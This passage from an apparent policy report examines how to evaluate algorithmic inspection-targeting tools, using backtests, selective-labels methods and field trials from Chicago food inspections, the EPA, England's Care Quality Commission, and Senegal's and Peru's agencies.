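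Researchers developed such methods largely by studying bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A court learns whether defendants would miss their hearings only if the judge releases them, so release reveals the outcome, as an inspection does. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and removes those the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare how often the remaining defendants and those released by the stricter judge went on to cause problems. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also uses differences in strictness to compare an algorithm with judges.

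An inspectorate could start by testing the model on the records of its most active official. Suppose this official inspected 300 of 1,000 sites, while a more selective colleague inspected 100 of another 1,000 and found 22 violators. If the model's top 100 among the 300 inspected sites include 35 violators, it has outperformed the colleague with the same number of visits. But the model picked only from sites that a person had already thought worth visiting. The result therefore supports using the model to narrow down an official's selection, but it is weaker evidence for using it to choose from all 1,000 sites.

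These methods work only if the officials' sites are comparable. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, but inspectorates tend to give their staff territories or specialities, so an official who makes more visits may have a worse district. Officials must also record violations by the same standard. If the most active inspector also cites firms for trivial faults, the sites the tool picks will seem to have more violations than they do, and the tool will seem better at finding violators than it is. Even when both conditions hold, the range of possible violation rates can stay wide. If no official inspects more than half of the high-scoring sites, one official's records will leave a range of at least 50 percentage points.

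Combining officials' records can narrow the range of possible hit rates for a tool. D'Amour explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this with groups working under different policies. Suppose a lottery assigns sites to two offices. Of every 100 sites that the tool would choose, the first office visits 30 and finds 20 violators and 10 compliant sites. The other 70 could all be compliant or all be violators, so the hit rate is between 20% and 90%. The second office visits 60 and finds 15 violators and 45 compliant sites, so the hit rate is between 15% and 55%. Taking the higher minimum and the lower maximum gives a range of 20% to 55%.

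Analysts can partly check whether the assumptions hold. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* proposes a test based on how fast average outcomes can change as judges become stricter. For inspections, this means that five extra visits can reveal at most five extra violators. If one official visits 40 of every 100 sites and finds 10 violators, while another visits 45 and finds 18, the five extra visits can't account for all eight extra violators. The second official must have worse sites, a stricter standard or more skill at choosing which sites to visit. Analysts have good reason to distrust a result that fails this test, though passing it does not prove that the assumptions are true.

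Interpreting past inspection decisions also requires assumptions about what officials were trying to achieve. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that without assumptions about judges' preferences and the missing outcomes, no pattern of bail decisions can prove that a judge predicts badly. The judge may have private information, or may care more about the harm of jailing some defendants than others. Similarly, an official who skips a high-scoring site may expect to find no violation there, or only one that would do little harm.

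Rambachan assumes that only certain characteristics, such as race, directly affect a judge's preferences. Because New York City assigns judges almost at random, it is also possible to estimate the highest rate at which jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Rambachan then looks for groups of defendants whose risk a judge ranked in the wrong order. If the people a judge released missed court more often than that highest rate for a jailed group of the same race, neither private information nor preferences based on the assumed characteristics can explain the choice.

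By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013, mostly about defendants with very high or very low risk. Letting an algorithm decide only these extreme cases for those judges did at least as well as the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Letting it decide all their cases could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs missed hearings against time in jail. Rambachan also points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges, so their conclusions apply only where judges have the same preferences and private information. Similarly, a tool could be worth following for an inspectorate's most extreme scores even if officials should keep control of the rest.

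### The Clean Water Act simulation

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when an agency inspects only a small share of its sites. Under the US Clean Water Act, federal and state regulators are responsible for more than 300,000 facilities and inspect less than 10% of them a year, according to *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (Jordan, 2018). Hino, Benami and Brooks, whose estimate of doubled detection appeared in the first section, trained models on past inspections to predict which facilities would fail, using features such as location, industry and inspection history. They then scored every facility, including those not yet inspected, and simulated four ways of reallocating the inspections.

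With the fewest constraints, the simulation predicted up to seven times as many violations as current practice finds, but the researchers considered this scenario unrealistic. When they kept a minimum chance of inspection for every facility and respected differences in states' inspection budgets, it predicted about twice as many. The share of inspections that find a violation can't exceed 100%, so a sevenfold gain from the same number of inspections is possible only if at most one in seven finds a violation now. An agency that already finds violations in a third of its inspections can at most triple that number.

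Both the sevenfold and the twofold gains are predictions. Uninspected facilities had no recorded outcomes, so the simulation used the model's predictions of violations there. If the model overestimates the risk at some of these facilities, they rank too high and also inflate the predicted total. The simulation is a good reason to run a field trial, but an agency should not use it to promise its legislature that inspections will find twice as many violations. The drop from a sevenfold to a twofold gain is more informative, because it shows how much of a theoretical gain can disappear once a regulator has to cover every state and give every facility some chance of a visit.

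### Chicago's food inspection model

Chicago's health department had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 restaurants, shops and other food establishments. The city built a model to reorder routine inspections so that inspectors would reach the worst places sooner. The model predicted which establishments would have a critical violation, an immediate health hazard such as food kept at the wrong temperature.

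*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports that the city's analysts trained the model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014 and tested it on 1,637 from September and October 2014. Inspectors had carried out the test inspections in their usual order. The analysts then reordered these inspections by risk score, keeping the number per day the same, and worked out when inspectors would have found each violation.

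Inspectors had found critical violations at 258 establishments, 141 of them (55%) in the first half of the test. If they had followed the model's order, they would have found 178 (69%) in the first half, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. They would have found violations about 7.4 days earlier on average, but the standard deviation was 25 days, and they would have found some violations later.

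Inspectors had visited all 1,637 establishments, so the analysts had an outcome for every one and the backtest largely avoided the problem of selective labels. But the analysts had to assume that a restaurant with a violation in early September would also have had one in late October. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, because temperature-related violations were more common in summer. The model also used the day's high temperature at the time of the actual visit, which schedulers can't know weeks ahead. This probably mattered little, since a 20°F increase raised the predicted odds of a violation by only about 10%.

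The city called the exercise a "double-blind retrodiction", and Schenk, who led the project, described it as a "citywide experiment" after which inspectors found critical violations 25% faster. But no inspector followed the model's order during the test. The 25% refers to the 37 additional establishments in the first half, which increased the number found by then by about a quarter. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* correctly noted that the pilot did not mean inspectors were finding more violations. In July 2015, the City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* said the department was now using the model as a result of the simulation.

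#### How much of the score was about the inspector

The inspectors were the strongest predictors in the model. To protect their privacy, the city had put them into six colour-named groups according to how often they cited critical violations. Inspectors in the purple group cited a critical violation in 41% of their visits, and those in the brown group in only 2.5%. In the model, changing the inspector from brown to purple multiplied the odds of a violation by about 17, whereas a critical violation at the restaurant's previous inspection multiplied them by no more than about 1.5.

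*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents strong evidence that citation rates differed mainly because of how inspectors worked, rather than because the purple group had dirtier restaurants. At restaurants visited by inspectors from more than one group, the purple group cited critical violations in 40% of visits and the brown group in 2.5%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean carelessness, because some inspectors may help owners fix a problem on the spot instead of issuing a citation.

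A targeting model could appear to find violations sooner just by scheduling stricter inspectors' visits earlier. In a hypothetical example, two inspectors each visit 100 equally dirty restaurants over two months. One cites 40 of them and the other cites 10. If their visits are in mixed order, about half of the 50 citations come in the first month. If a model moves all the stricter inspector's visits to the first month, 80% of the citations come in that month, even though those restaurants are no dirtier than the others.

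In Chicago's simulation, similarly, the model placed all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234 visits, and 43 of them had critical violations. Singh and colleagues found that the model in effect scheduled the inspector groups by citation rate, from highest to lowest. In practice, the department could hardly send out the purple inspectors first while the others waited. If it gave some of the purple inspectors' visits to others, many of the expected citations might never appear. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that part of the gain may be illusory.

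Kannan and colleagues describe the variable as the group of the inspector who last visited the restaurant, while Singh and colleagues describe it as the group of the inspector making the current visit. The city's list of predictors includes "inspector assigned", which fits the second description better. In either case, a restaurant could move up the inspection list because of an inspector it had not chosen.

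The effect also differed by neighbourhood, because purple inspectors worked almost entirely in the north and centre of the city. In two of Chicago's nine regions, inspectors following the model's order would have found violations at least 10 days later than the citywide average. Removing the inspector variable and retraining the model reduced but did not eliminate the differences between groups of inspectors, probably because other predictors were correlated with who did the inspecting. Singh and colleagues got better results from a simpler solution, which kept each group's daily number of visits unchanged and used the model only to reorder the restaurants within each group. Some of the simulated gain was lost, but inspectors would still have found violations sooner than in the original order, and they could more realistically follow such a schedule.

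#### After the city adopted the model

Kannan and colleagues also looked for a benefit after the department began using the model in 2015. They had records of 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints, from January 2010 to June 2018. They could not measure how much earlier inspectors found violations, because nobody knew when each visit would have happened without the model. They reasoned that if routine inspections caught problems earlier, complaint inspections should find violations no more often than before. But both routine and complaint inspections found violations more often.

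This does not show that the model failed. Inspectors may have become stricter, or the mix of restaurants may have changed. Department staff also told the researchers that changes made after feedback from the state health department could explain the rise. Any of these could hide a real benefit or create the appearance of one. The city could have learned much more by introducing the model in some districts before others, in an order chosen by lottery.

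The simulation also assumed that inspectors would eventually reach every restaurant on the list. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food Establishment Inspections* (2016) found the department seriously understaffed and unable to say when, if ever, it had last met the required inspection frequency. The office reported that only 43.9% of high-risk establishments received both required inspections in 2015. A restaurant near the bottom of the list could therefore miss an inspection altogether. The ranking could have mattered more than the city intended, and a test that measured only days gained would not have captured this.

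### The Care Quality Commission's risk scores

England's Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care, planned to target later inspections using risk scores from a tool called Intelligent Monitoring. But first it committed to inspecting every NHS hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals), whatever its score. This provides a rare chance to see what inspectors find at trusts the tool would have left out. The tool combined about 150 indicators for each trust, including death rates, waiting times and whistleblowers' reports. Each indicator scored 0, 1 or 2, and the risk score was the total as a percentage of the worst possible total.

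Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring*, matched the scores with the ratings from 103 later inspections. They counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors rated it "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate".

| Risk score before inspection | Inspections | Performing poorly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1 to 3) | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Low (bands 4 to 6) | 53 | 43 | 81% |

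If the commission had inspected only the high-risk trusts, it would have found poor performance in 78% of inspections and might have concluded that the tool worked well. But the low-risk trusts were slightly more likely to perform poorly. Overall, the tool classified 47.6% of the inspections correctly, whereas labelling every trust high-risk would have been correct about 80% of the time.

The scores did somewhat better at picking out the worst trusts. Of the 27 inspections in the highest risk band, 6 ended in an "Inadequate" rating (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). This difference was only weakly significant. A commission that visited only the highest band would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts.

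The study is a limited test of the tool because the commission may have used other information to bring some inspections forward or delay others, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Inspectors' ratings may also be unreliable or measure different things from the indicators. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that machine learning might find a better combination of indicators than an unweighted total. But even a much better model would have helped little in choosing which trusts to visit, because four-fifths of them were performing poorly. It would have been more useful for identifying the small number that were dangerous.

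### Drift and feedback

A model that did well in a fair backtest can become less accurate as firms adopt new equipment, businesses change owners, and legislators rewrite the rules. Researchers call this drift. Chicago introduced a new food code in July 2018 that changed how inspectors classify violations, so the outcome the model was trained to predict no longer matched what they recorded. Retraining on the new records was difficult at first because inspectors visited some restaurants only once every year or two. Kannan and colleagues recommended matching the old violation codes to the new ones, training on the combined records, and keeping the most recent year for testing.

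An agency can estimate how quickly a model goes out of date by training it on records up to, say, 2020 and testing it separately on each of the next four years. If the hit rate among the top choices falls from 40% in the first year to 25% in the fourth, the agency should retrain more often than every four years. This test also lacks outcomes for sites that officials did not visit, so the agency should check whether the drop merely reflects a change in which high-scoring sites they visited.

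Retraining creates a different problem once the model helps choose inspections, because the agency trains each new version on sites that the last one selected. Suppose 10% of sites in both the north and the south of a region are in violation. By chance, the first 100 inspections in the north find 12 violators and the first 100 in the south find 8. Guided by a model trained on these results, the agency makes its next 200 inspections in the north and finds 20 violators. The north's estimated rate is now 32 out of 300, or about 11%, while the south's is still 8%. More inspections in the north will bring its estimate close to the true 10%, but without inspections in the south, the estimate there will stay at 8% even if standards collapse.

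Inspectors can strengthen such a loop by looking harder at sites they believe are high-risk. Chicago did not show its inspectors the scores, but Kannan and colleagues point out that an inspector might guess that a restaurant scheduled early has a high score and judge it more strictly. The resulting citation would seem to confirm the prediction. Kannan and colleagues considered the risk of feedback lower in Chicago because inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant, but the department missed many inspections, which weakened this protection.

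Hino and colleagues recommended periodically retraining their water-pollution model and inspecting some facilities at random, regardless of their scores. The two measures work best together, because retraining can correct the model only for the kinds of sites where the agency still collects new inspection results, and random inspections (covered in a later section) provide some results from every kind.

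## Field trials that compare algorithms with inspectors

A backtest can use only the outcomes that past inspectors recorded. In a field trial, inspectors also visit sites that the tool chose and officials would have skipped, and record what they find. Few agencies have run such a trial, and the results are mixed. In the United States, inspectors found serious hazardous waste violations about 80% more often at sites a model chose than at sites officials chose. In Senegal, tax inspectors found much more evasion in cases they picked themselves than in cases an algorithm picked.

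The right design depends on what the agency wants to know. To learn whether the tool or its staff picks better sites, it can have each choose part of the inspection list. To learn whether officials find more with the tool's advice, it can show the scores to a randomly chosen group of them. If staff in the same office would share the scores anyway, it can introduce the tool office by office in random order. If the new method's main attraction is its lower cost, the agency can test whether it performs worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

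### Splitting the inspection list

Suppose the invented agency uses the targeting tool to select sites for half of its 1,000 inspections and has its officials select sites for the other half. Both select from the same 10,000 sites, and the officials make their choices before they see the tool's list. The agency then merges the lists and uses a lottery to decide who inspects each site and when, so a strict inspector or a month of bad weather affects both lists about equally. The agency doesn't need to assign sites to the two lists at random, because it wants to compare the two sets of choices.

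Inspectors should not know whether the tool or the officials chose a site, a precaution called blinding. Inspectors who know may look less closely at the tool's sites if they distrust it, or more closely if they believe in it. Suppose 30% of the sites on each list are in violation, and inspectors find every violation on the officials' list but overlook one in five on the tool's. The tool's hit rate will be 24% and the officials' 30%, so the tool will seem worse at choosing sites.

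Some sites will be on both lists, and the way the agency counts them can change the result. Suppose the tool and the officials each pick 500 sites, and 100 sites are on both lists. Inspectors find violations at 60 of the 100 shared sites, 140 of the 400 that only the tool chose, and 80 of the 400 that only the officials chose. If the agency visits each shared site once and counts the result for both sides, the tool's hit rate is 40% and the officials' is 28%. But if it counts the shared sites only for the officials, it has to replace them on the tool's list with 100 sites from further down the tool's ranking. If 25 of those replacements have violations, the tool's hit rate drops to 33%, and its lead shrinks from 12 percentage points to 5.

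The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a split list to test a model for choosing which producers of hazardous waste to inspect. Researchers at the UChicago Energy & Environment Lab developed the model. They trained it on records from 2000 to 2013, including each facility's location, industry and history under hazardous waste and other environmental laws, and tested it on 2014 (Greenstone, 2018, *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting*). According to the lab, the model did better than the EPA's past choices in this backtest, but regulators remained unconvinced, so the lab proposed a contest. *Are Inspections Going to Waste?* (Meckel, 2019) explains that the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect over several years, all from the "large quantity generators", which produce the most hazardous waste.

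In the preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the sites the EPA chose and 40% of the sites the model chose. The lab reports an 82% improvement, which matches these rates (40 ÷ 22 = 1.82), while *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* reports 79%. Both figures are well above the 46% improvement that the backtest predicted from records of only about 2% of sites, possibly because in the field the model could also pick sites with violations that officials had overlooked.

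The trial is good evidence that the model chose sites better than the EPA did, but weaker evidence for the gains that Greenstone projected. The EPA made about 1,190 hazardous waste inspections in the 2017 financial year. Greenstone calculated that the model could have found an additional 214 severe violators with the same number of inspections, or the same number of violators with 535 fewer inspections. The first figure is 1,190 multiplied by the gap of 18 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the model would keep its 40% hit rate if it chose every site instead of half of them, even though it would have to go further down its ranking. It also assumes that the rate would hold for any inspections outside the group of large producers in the trial. The true gain would probably be smaller, but still worthwhile.

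Greenstone also doesn't state in the slides whether the inspectors knew which sites the model had chosen. If they knew, this could have biased the results in either direction, since regional staff who doubted the model might have searched its sites less thoroughly. An 18-point gap would be hard to explain by this bias alone. The EPA has since decided to use the model nationwide in its hazardous waste programme.

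### How many inspections a trial needs

A trial with too few inspections can miss a real improvement or mistake luck for one. Researchers usually plan for 5% significance, meaning that they accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference they are looking for if it exists. For two hit rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of inspections in each group is:

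inspections per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. To distinguish a rate of 22% from one of 40%, an agency needs 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0324, or about 100 inspections per group. To distinguish 22% from 26%, it needs about 1,800 per group.

| Hit rate without the tool | Hit rate with the tool | Inspections needed in each group |
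|---|---|---|
| 22% | 40% | about 100 |
| 22% | 30% | about 470 |
| 22% | 26% | about 1,800 |
| 22% | 24% | about 6,900 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,100 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of inspections needed. With its 1,000 inspections a year split equally, the invented agency could detect a rise from 22% to 30% in one year, but would need more than three and a half years to detect a rise to 26%. The last row shows why trials are harder where violations are rare. Detecting a doubling of the hit rate from 2% to 4% takes about 17 times as many inspections as detecting a doubling from 22% to 44%.

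Greenstone's slides give the two EPA hit rates but not the number of inspections. If the model and the officials each chose 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap would run from about 5 to 31 points. With 500 each, it would run from about 12 to 24. The model beats the officials in either case, but the size of its advantage is much less certain in the smaller trial.

Trials that measure the money recovered need even more cases, because a few very large recoveries can dominate the average. If an agency recovers €10,000 from most firms and €5 million from one, it can't learn much from 100 audits about which method brings in more.

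### Cases that inspectors never carry out

Inspectors rarely complete every case on a list. If they skip more of the tool's cases than their own, the agency has to decide which cases to count. In this example, the tool and the inspectors each have 500 places on the list.

| | Officials' list | Tool's list |
|---|---|---|
| Sites assigned | 500 | 500 |
| Sites inspected | 450 | 300 |
| Violators found | 108 | 105 |
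| Share of inspected sites | 24% | 35% |
| Share of assigned sites | 21.6% | 21% |

The tool is far ahead when judged by completed inspections but slightly behind when judged by assigned sites. The 35% may be misleading, because inspectors could have skipped the tool's least promising sites after a quick look at the file, which would have raised its hit rate. The share of assigned sites is a safer measure of what the agency gets if it adopts the tool and its staff behave as they did in the trial. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. But it can't show whether the tool selected poor sites or staff failed to follow up on good ones, so an agency should report both rows. It should also find out what inspectors did with the time they saved by skipping cases.

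Senegal's tax administration compared two ways of choosing its planned audits in a large trial. From 2018, inspectors chose about half of the annual audit programme and an algorithm chose the other half. The programme included full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises, and desk audits, which one inspector does from the office. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and that these audits detected 47% less evasion than those the inspectors chose. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

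An earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the figures at 18 points and 89%. The newer figures replace these, and Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) repeat them in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. In a review for the World Bank, also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code on the original data and reproduced every main table and figure. This rules out an error between the data and the published results, but it does not test the assumptions behind those results. The completion gap barely changed between versions while the evasion gap nearly halved, so the direction of the evasion result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

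The algorithm was a transparent scoring formula, not a machine-learning model. It gave a firm points for discrepancies, such as declaring less turnover than customs records implied, and for anomalies, such as an unusually low profit margin for its sector. The researchers set the weights by judgement and added up each firm's points over four years. They explained the formula to staff at a workshop, and the head of the tax authority urged inspectors to treat the algorithm's cases the same way as those chosen by inspectors.

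Several features of the trial probably affected the result. According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), inspectors proposed their cases before they knew what the algorithm would choose, which kept the selections independent. When both chose the same firm, the algorithm had to take the firm with the next-highest score instead. This put the algorithm at only a small disadvantage, because the two selections overlapped on just 16 of 317 full audits and 33 of 798 desk audits in the first year. Inspectors also chose larger firms. Firms on their list had declared turnover more than 50% higher on average than those on the algorithm's list, and a large firm that evades the same share of its tax as a small one owes much more.

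The inspectors were not blinded, and always knew which cases were their own. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the algorithm's cases were labelled "New methods" in the inspectors' spreadsheets. Some desk audits chosen by lottery had the same label, so inspectors could not tell the algorithm's picks from random ones. The researchers also put the cases in random order but could not make inspectors follow it.

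That 2022 version relied on partial records, and later versions have superseded its findings on evasion, but its counts show that inspectors followed the programme only loosely. Over three years they started 198 of the 451 full audits on the algorithm's list (44%) and 304 of the 533 on their own list (57%). They also started 419 full audits that were on neither list. Nearly three-quarters of desk audits were also on neither list. Because the office did so much work outside the plan, even a perfect algorithm would have had limited influence on it.

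Informed readers can reasonably draw different lessons from these results. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* treats implementation as the main bottleneck, which suggests that managers should make sure staff do the audits. Bachas and colleagues put more weight on the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. If they are right, inspectors may have skipped the algorithm's cases because they could see the cases were poor, and forcing them to do every one would waste time. An agency could find out by requiring inspectors to complete a random sample of the skipped cases. If those audits uncovered as much evasion as the ones inspectors chose themselves, the problem would be the failure to complete audits rather than the algorithm's choice of cases.

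### Randomising officials, offices or areas

A split list shows who chooses better when the tool and the officials work separately, but most agencies plan to give officials a score and let them decide how to use it. An agency can test this arrangement by randomly choosing which officials see the scores and comparing what the two groups find. Some officials will override the tool's advice, as a later section discusses. The comparison should include them because the agency wants to know the effect of providing the tool, whether or not officials follow its advice.

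The main danger is spillover, in which the tool affects the group meant to work without it. Officials may tell colleagues about a high score or compete with them for the same sites. Suppose two officials share a district and would normally find 10 violators each. One gets the scores and finds 15, including 3 that the other would have found, so the other now finds 7. The trial shows an advantage of 8 violators, but the district's total has risen only from 20 to 22. Giving the officials separate territories before the trial would prevent this.

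Alternatively, the agency can randomise whole offices. If it plans to introduce the tool everywhere, it can choose the order by lottery and compare offices that have the tool with those still waiting. Every office gets it in the end, which makes this design easier for staff and politicians to accept. The drawback is that inspections in the same office tend to resemble each other, because they share a manager, a local economy and habits of recording. They therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated inspections. Researchers multiply the required sample by:

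1 + (inspections per office − 1) × similarity within offices

Similarity (the intraclass correlation) runs from 0, if inspections in the same office are no more alike than any others, to 1, if all inspections in the same office have the same result. With 50 inspections per office and a similarity of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. In a simple comparison of offices with and without the tool, distinguishing a rate of 22% from one of 40% would take about 345 inspections in each group, or seven offices. Distinguishing 22% from 26% would take about 125 offices in each group, more than most agencies have. Comparing each office with its own earlier results can reduce these numbers, but a small agency may still do better with a split list.

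The EPA's next trial would give inspectors scores in stages from a new model for enforcing the Clean Air Act. J-PAL, a research network that funds randomised trials, lists the proposal, *The Robot Made Me Do It*, in its Winter 2026 funding round and reports no results. The researchers estimate that the model could almost double the rate at which inspectors detect violations, but this is still a prediction, like the backtests in the previous section. They plan to survey and interview inspectors before and after, and to measure pollution using satellites as well as the agency's records. The satellite data could be especially valuable because they cover facilities that nobody inspects and could show whether the air got cleaner or inspectors merely wrote more citations.

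#### Assigning cases to staff in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, randomised its staff to test a different use of algorithms, which was to assign cases to legal analysts. Inspectors had already visited the firms and reported possible offences. The analysts then had to decide each case within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve with an extension, or else drop it. Managers normally assigned the cases, but in 2023 the agency tried an algorithm that matched cases to the time each analyst had available, gave priority to cases close to their deadline and evened out workloads.

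*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) covers 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts and had managers distribute those cases among them. Both groups therefore worked on similar cases, so any difference between them should come from which analyst received which case.

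Analysts whose cases came from managers finished 44% of them by the end of the year, and those whose cases came from the algorithm finished 38%. After adjusting for differences in sector, cases and staff, the algorithm's cases were 5 percentage points less likely to be finished. This evidence is only suggestive, because the result was significant only at the 10% level, and without most of the adjustments it was 4 points and not significant. When the researchers reshuffled the groups 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, a gap this large came up about 7% of the time. Although there were 1,405 cases, the lottery assigned only 95 people, so a few unusually fast or slow analysts could have influenced the result.

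The explanation is plausible, though. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts about 15 percentage points more often, whereas the algorithm spread them almost evenly. Nearly all of the lost output was in complex cases. The managers apparently knew who could handle a difficult file, and the algorithm had no data on drafting skill or reliability under pressure. The managers' knowledge may have been especially useful that year, because the agency had just hired dozens of temporary analysts. The researchers found no effect on fines or appeals, but they could observe these mostly for cases that analysts had finished, so they could have missed a difference in quality.

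The trial may exaggerate the managers' advantage. The managers had to assign cases to only 39 analysts instead of 95, so they could give each decision more thought than usual. Ferreira and Cermeño León acknowledge this. More data would not remove this spillover, because the trial itself made the managers' job easier.

The agency also tested a gentler form of automation by showing suggested completion dates for some cases, again chosen at random. Analysts finished these cases on time about 4 percentage points more often, and the benefit was concentrated among analysts whose managers had chosen their cases. But analysts may have done the dated cases first and left others unfinished, in which case the comparison would count a change in order as a gain in output. The researchers found some signs that dates also raised total output, but this part of the evidence is not randomised because managers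 decided which of their analysts got the dated cases.

#### Valuing property in Dakar

The algorithm did much better in another trial by Senegal's tax administration. Between 2021 and 2023, the administration carried out a digital census of property in Dakar, the capital, and needed a rental value for each building to tax it. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomised 94 neighbourhoods containing more than 41,600 properties. In half of them, officials visited each property and judged its value, as they always had. In the other half, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite images and features that the officials recorded.

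The researchers then compared both sets of values with those of nationally certified assessors, who had valued 2,289 of the properties. The algorithm's average error was 45% smaller than the officials'. A second algorithm, which used only location and built area, without input from the officials, cut the error by 56%. The researchers calculated its values for the same neighbourhoods as the first algorithm's, so they did not need a separate group for it.

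The simpler version performed better because officials entered some building features incorrectly, and the first algorithm carried those errors into its valuations. When officials valued properties without an algorithm, they undervalued most of them, especially the expensive ones. As a result, owners in the cheapest fifth faced an effective tax rate of 3.8%, and those in the most expensive fifth 1.7%. Under the law, those rates should have been 4.4% and 8.6%. Using the simpler version would raise the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6%.

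The benchmark might favour the algorithms, because the researchers had also calibrated them on 4,916 of the assessors' values. The researchers tested the algorithms on properties left out of the calibration, and rebuilt them using values from their own surveys. The rebuilt versions were less accurate than the originals but still more accurate than the officials. The trial also avoids the usual problem of selective labels, because the assessors valued properties whether or not anyone suspected a mistake. Few inspectorates can establish the truth this way, because a second expert can value a house from the street but would have to audit a firm to learn how much tax it evaded.

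### Testing whether a cheaper method is no worse

Some new methods save money, and an agency would accept them if they found about as many violations as the old ones. An ordinary trial is a poor way to test this, because a small one will often show no significant difference even when the cheaper method is much worse. A non-inferiority trial avoids this problem because the agency must decide beforehand how large a drop in violations found it would accept.

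Suppose site visits find three violations per facility on average, and an agency decides that it could tolerate finding half a violation fewer per facility. If desk audits find 0.1 fewer, with a confidence interval from 0.4 fewer to 0.2 more, they pass, because even the worst plausible loss is less than half a violation. If they find the same number on average but the interval runs from 0.8 fewer to 0.8 more, they do not pass, because the trial hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss.

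Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources, which tried the manure detector described earlier, has agreed to such a trial for wastewater inspections. AEA RCT Registry's *A Randomized Experiment of Offsite Compliance Monitoring Activities in Environmental Regulations* (2026) describes the plan. Researchers randomly assign each facility due for inspection to either a desk audit or a site visit. They randomize separately for each inspector and half-year so that every inspector uses both methods, and inspectors fill in the same form each time. The researchers asked the department what margin it would accept. They will also compare the time and cost of the two methods. The registration, last updated in January 2026, contains no results and lists the trial as in development, with 66 facilities already assigned, about 60 more to follow and an end date of 31 December 2026.

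With about 63 facilities in each group, the trial can confirm only that desk audits are not much worse. If the two methods are equally good, the trial needs a margin of about half a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of showing this. If the number of violations per facility has a standard deviation of 2, the department would have to accept desk audits finding about one fewer violation per facility. Comparing facilities under the same inspector may reduce the margin needed a little. The researchers call the trial a pilot, which seems fair.

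Using the number of violations as the main outcome also has a weakness, because the totals could match even if desk audits missed the violations that do the most harm. Desk audits may be better at finding late reports and missing samples, but only a visit will reveal a leaking tank or a pipe that is not on the plans. An agency that wants to replace visits with an AI review of documents could use the same design, but should set a separate, stricter margin for serious violations.

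### Comparisons without a lottery

Some of the most striking results for targeting tools come from studies without random assignment. Google's FINDER system flagged restaurants by combining web searches for symptoms of food poisoning with data on where the people searching had recently been. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek et al., 2018) describes its use in Las Vegas and Chicago. Inspectors judged 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged to be unsafe, compared with 22.7% of those in the usual inspections.

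Compared with the EPA's similar-looking 40% and 22%, these two figures are much weaker evidence that the tool chooses better than officials. The EPA's staff and its model both had to pick the worst sites from the same list. FINDER flagged a small number of restaurants where people seemed to have just fallen ill, while routine inspectors have to visit every restaurant eventually, including the clean ones, so any reasonable set of tips should do better than routine inspections. Inspections prompted by customers' complaints would be a closer comparison, because they also start from a recent sign of trouble. A health department could settle the question by setting aside 200 extra visits, letting FINDER choose half and experienced officials the other half, and not telling inspectors who had chosen each one.

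Results from customs and tax offices need similar care. The International Growth Centre describes an algorithm in Paraguay that raises the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% while cutting full inspections by around 70%. As the first section showed, a hit rate can rise simply because an agency inspects less, but that explains only part of this increase. If customs officers used to make 1,000 inspections, they would have found 180 frauds. With the algorithm, they would make 300 inspections and find 219. The hit rate quadruples, but the number of frauds found rises by only about a fifth. Faster clearance for honest importers may be the larger benefit.

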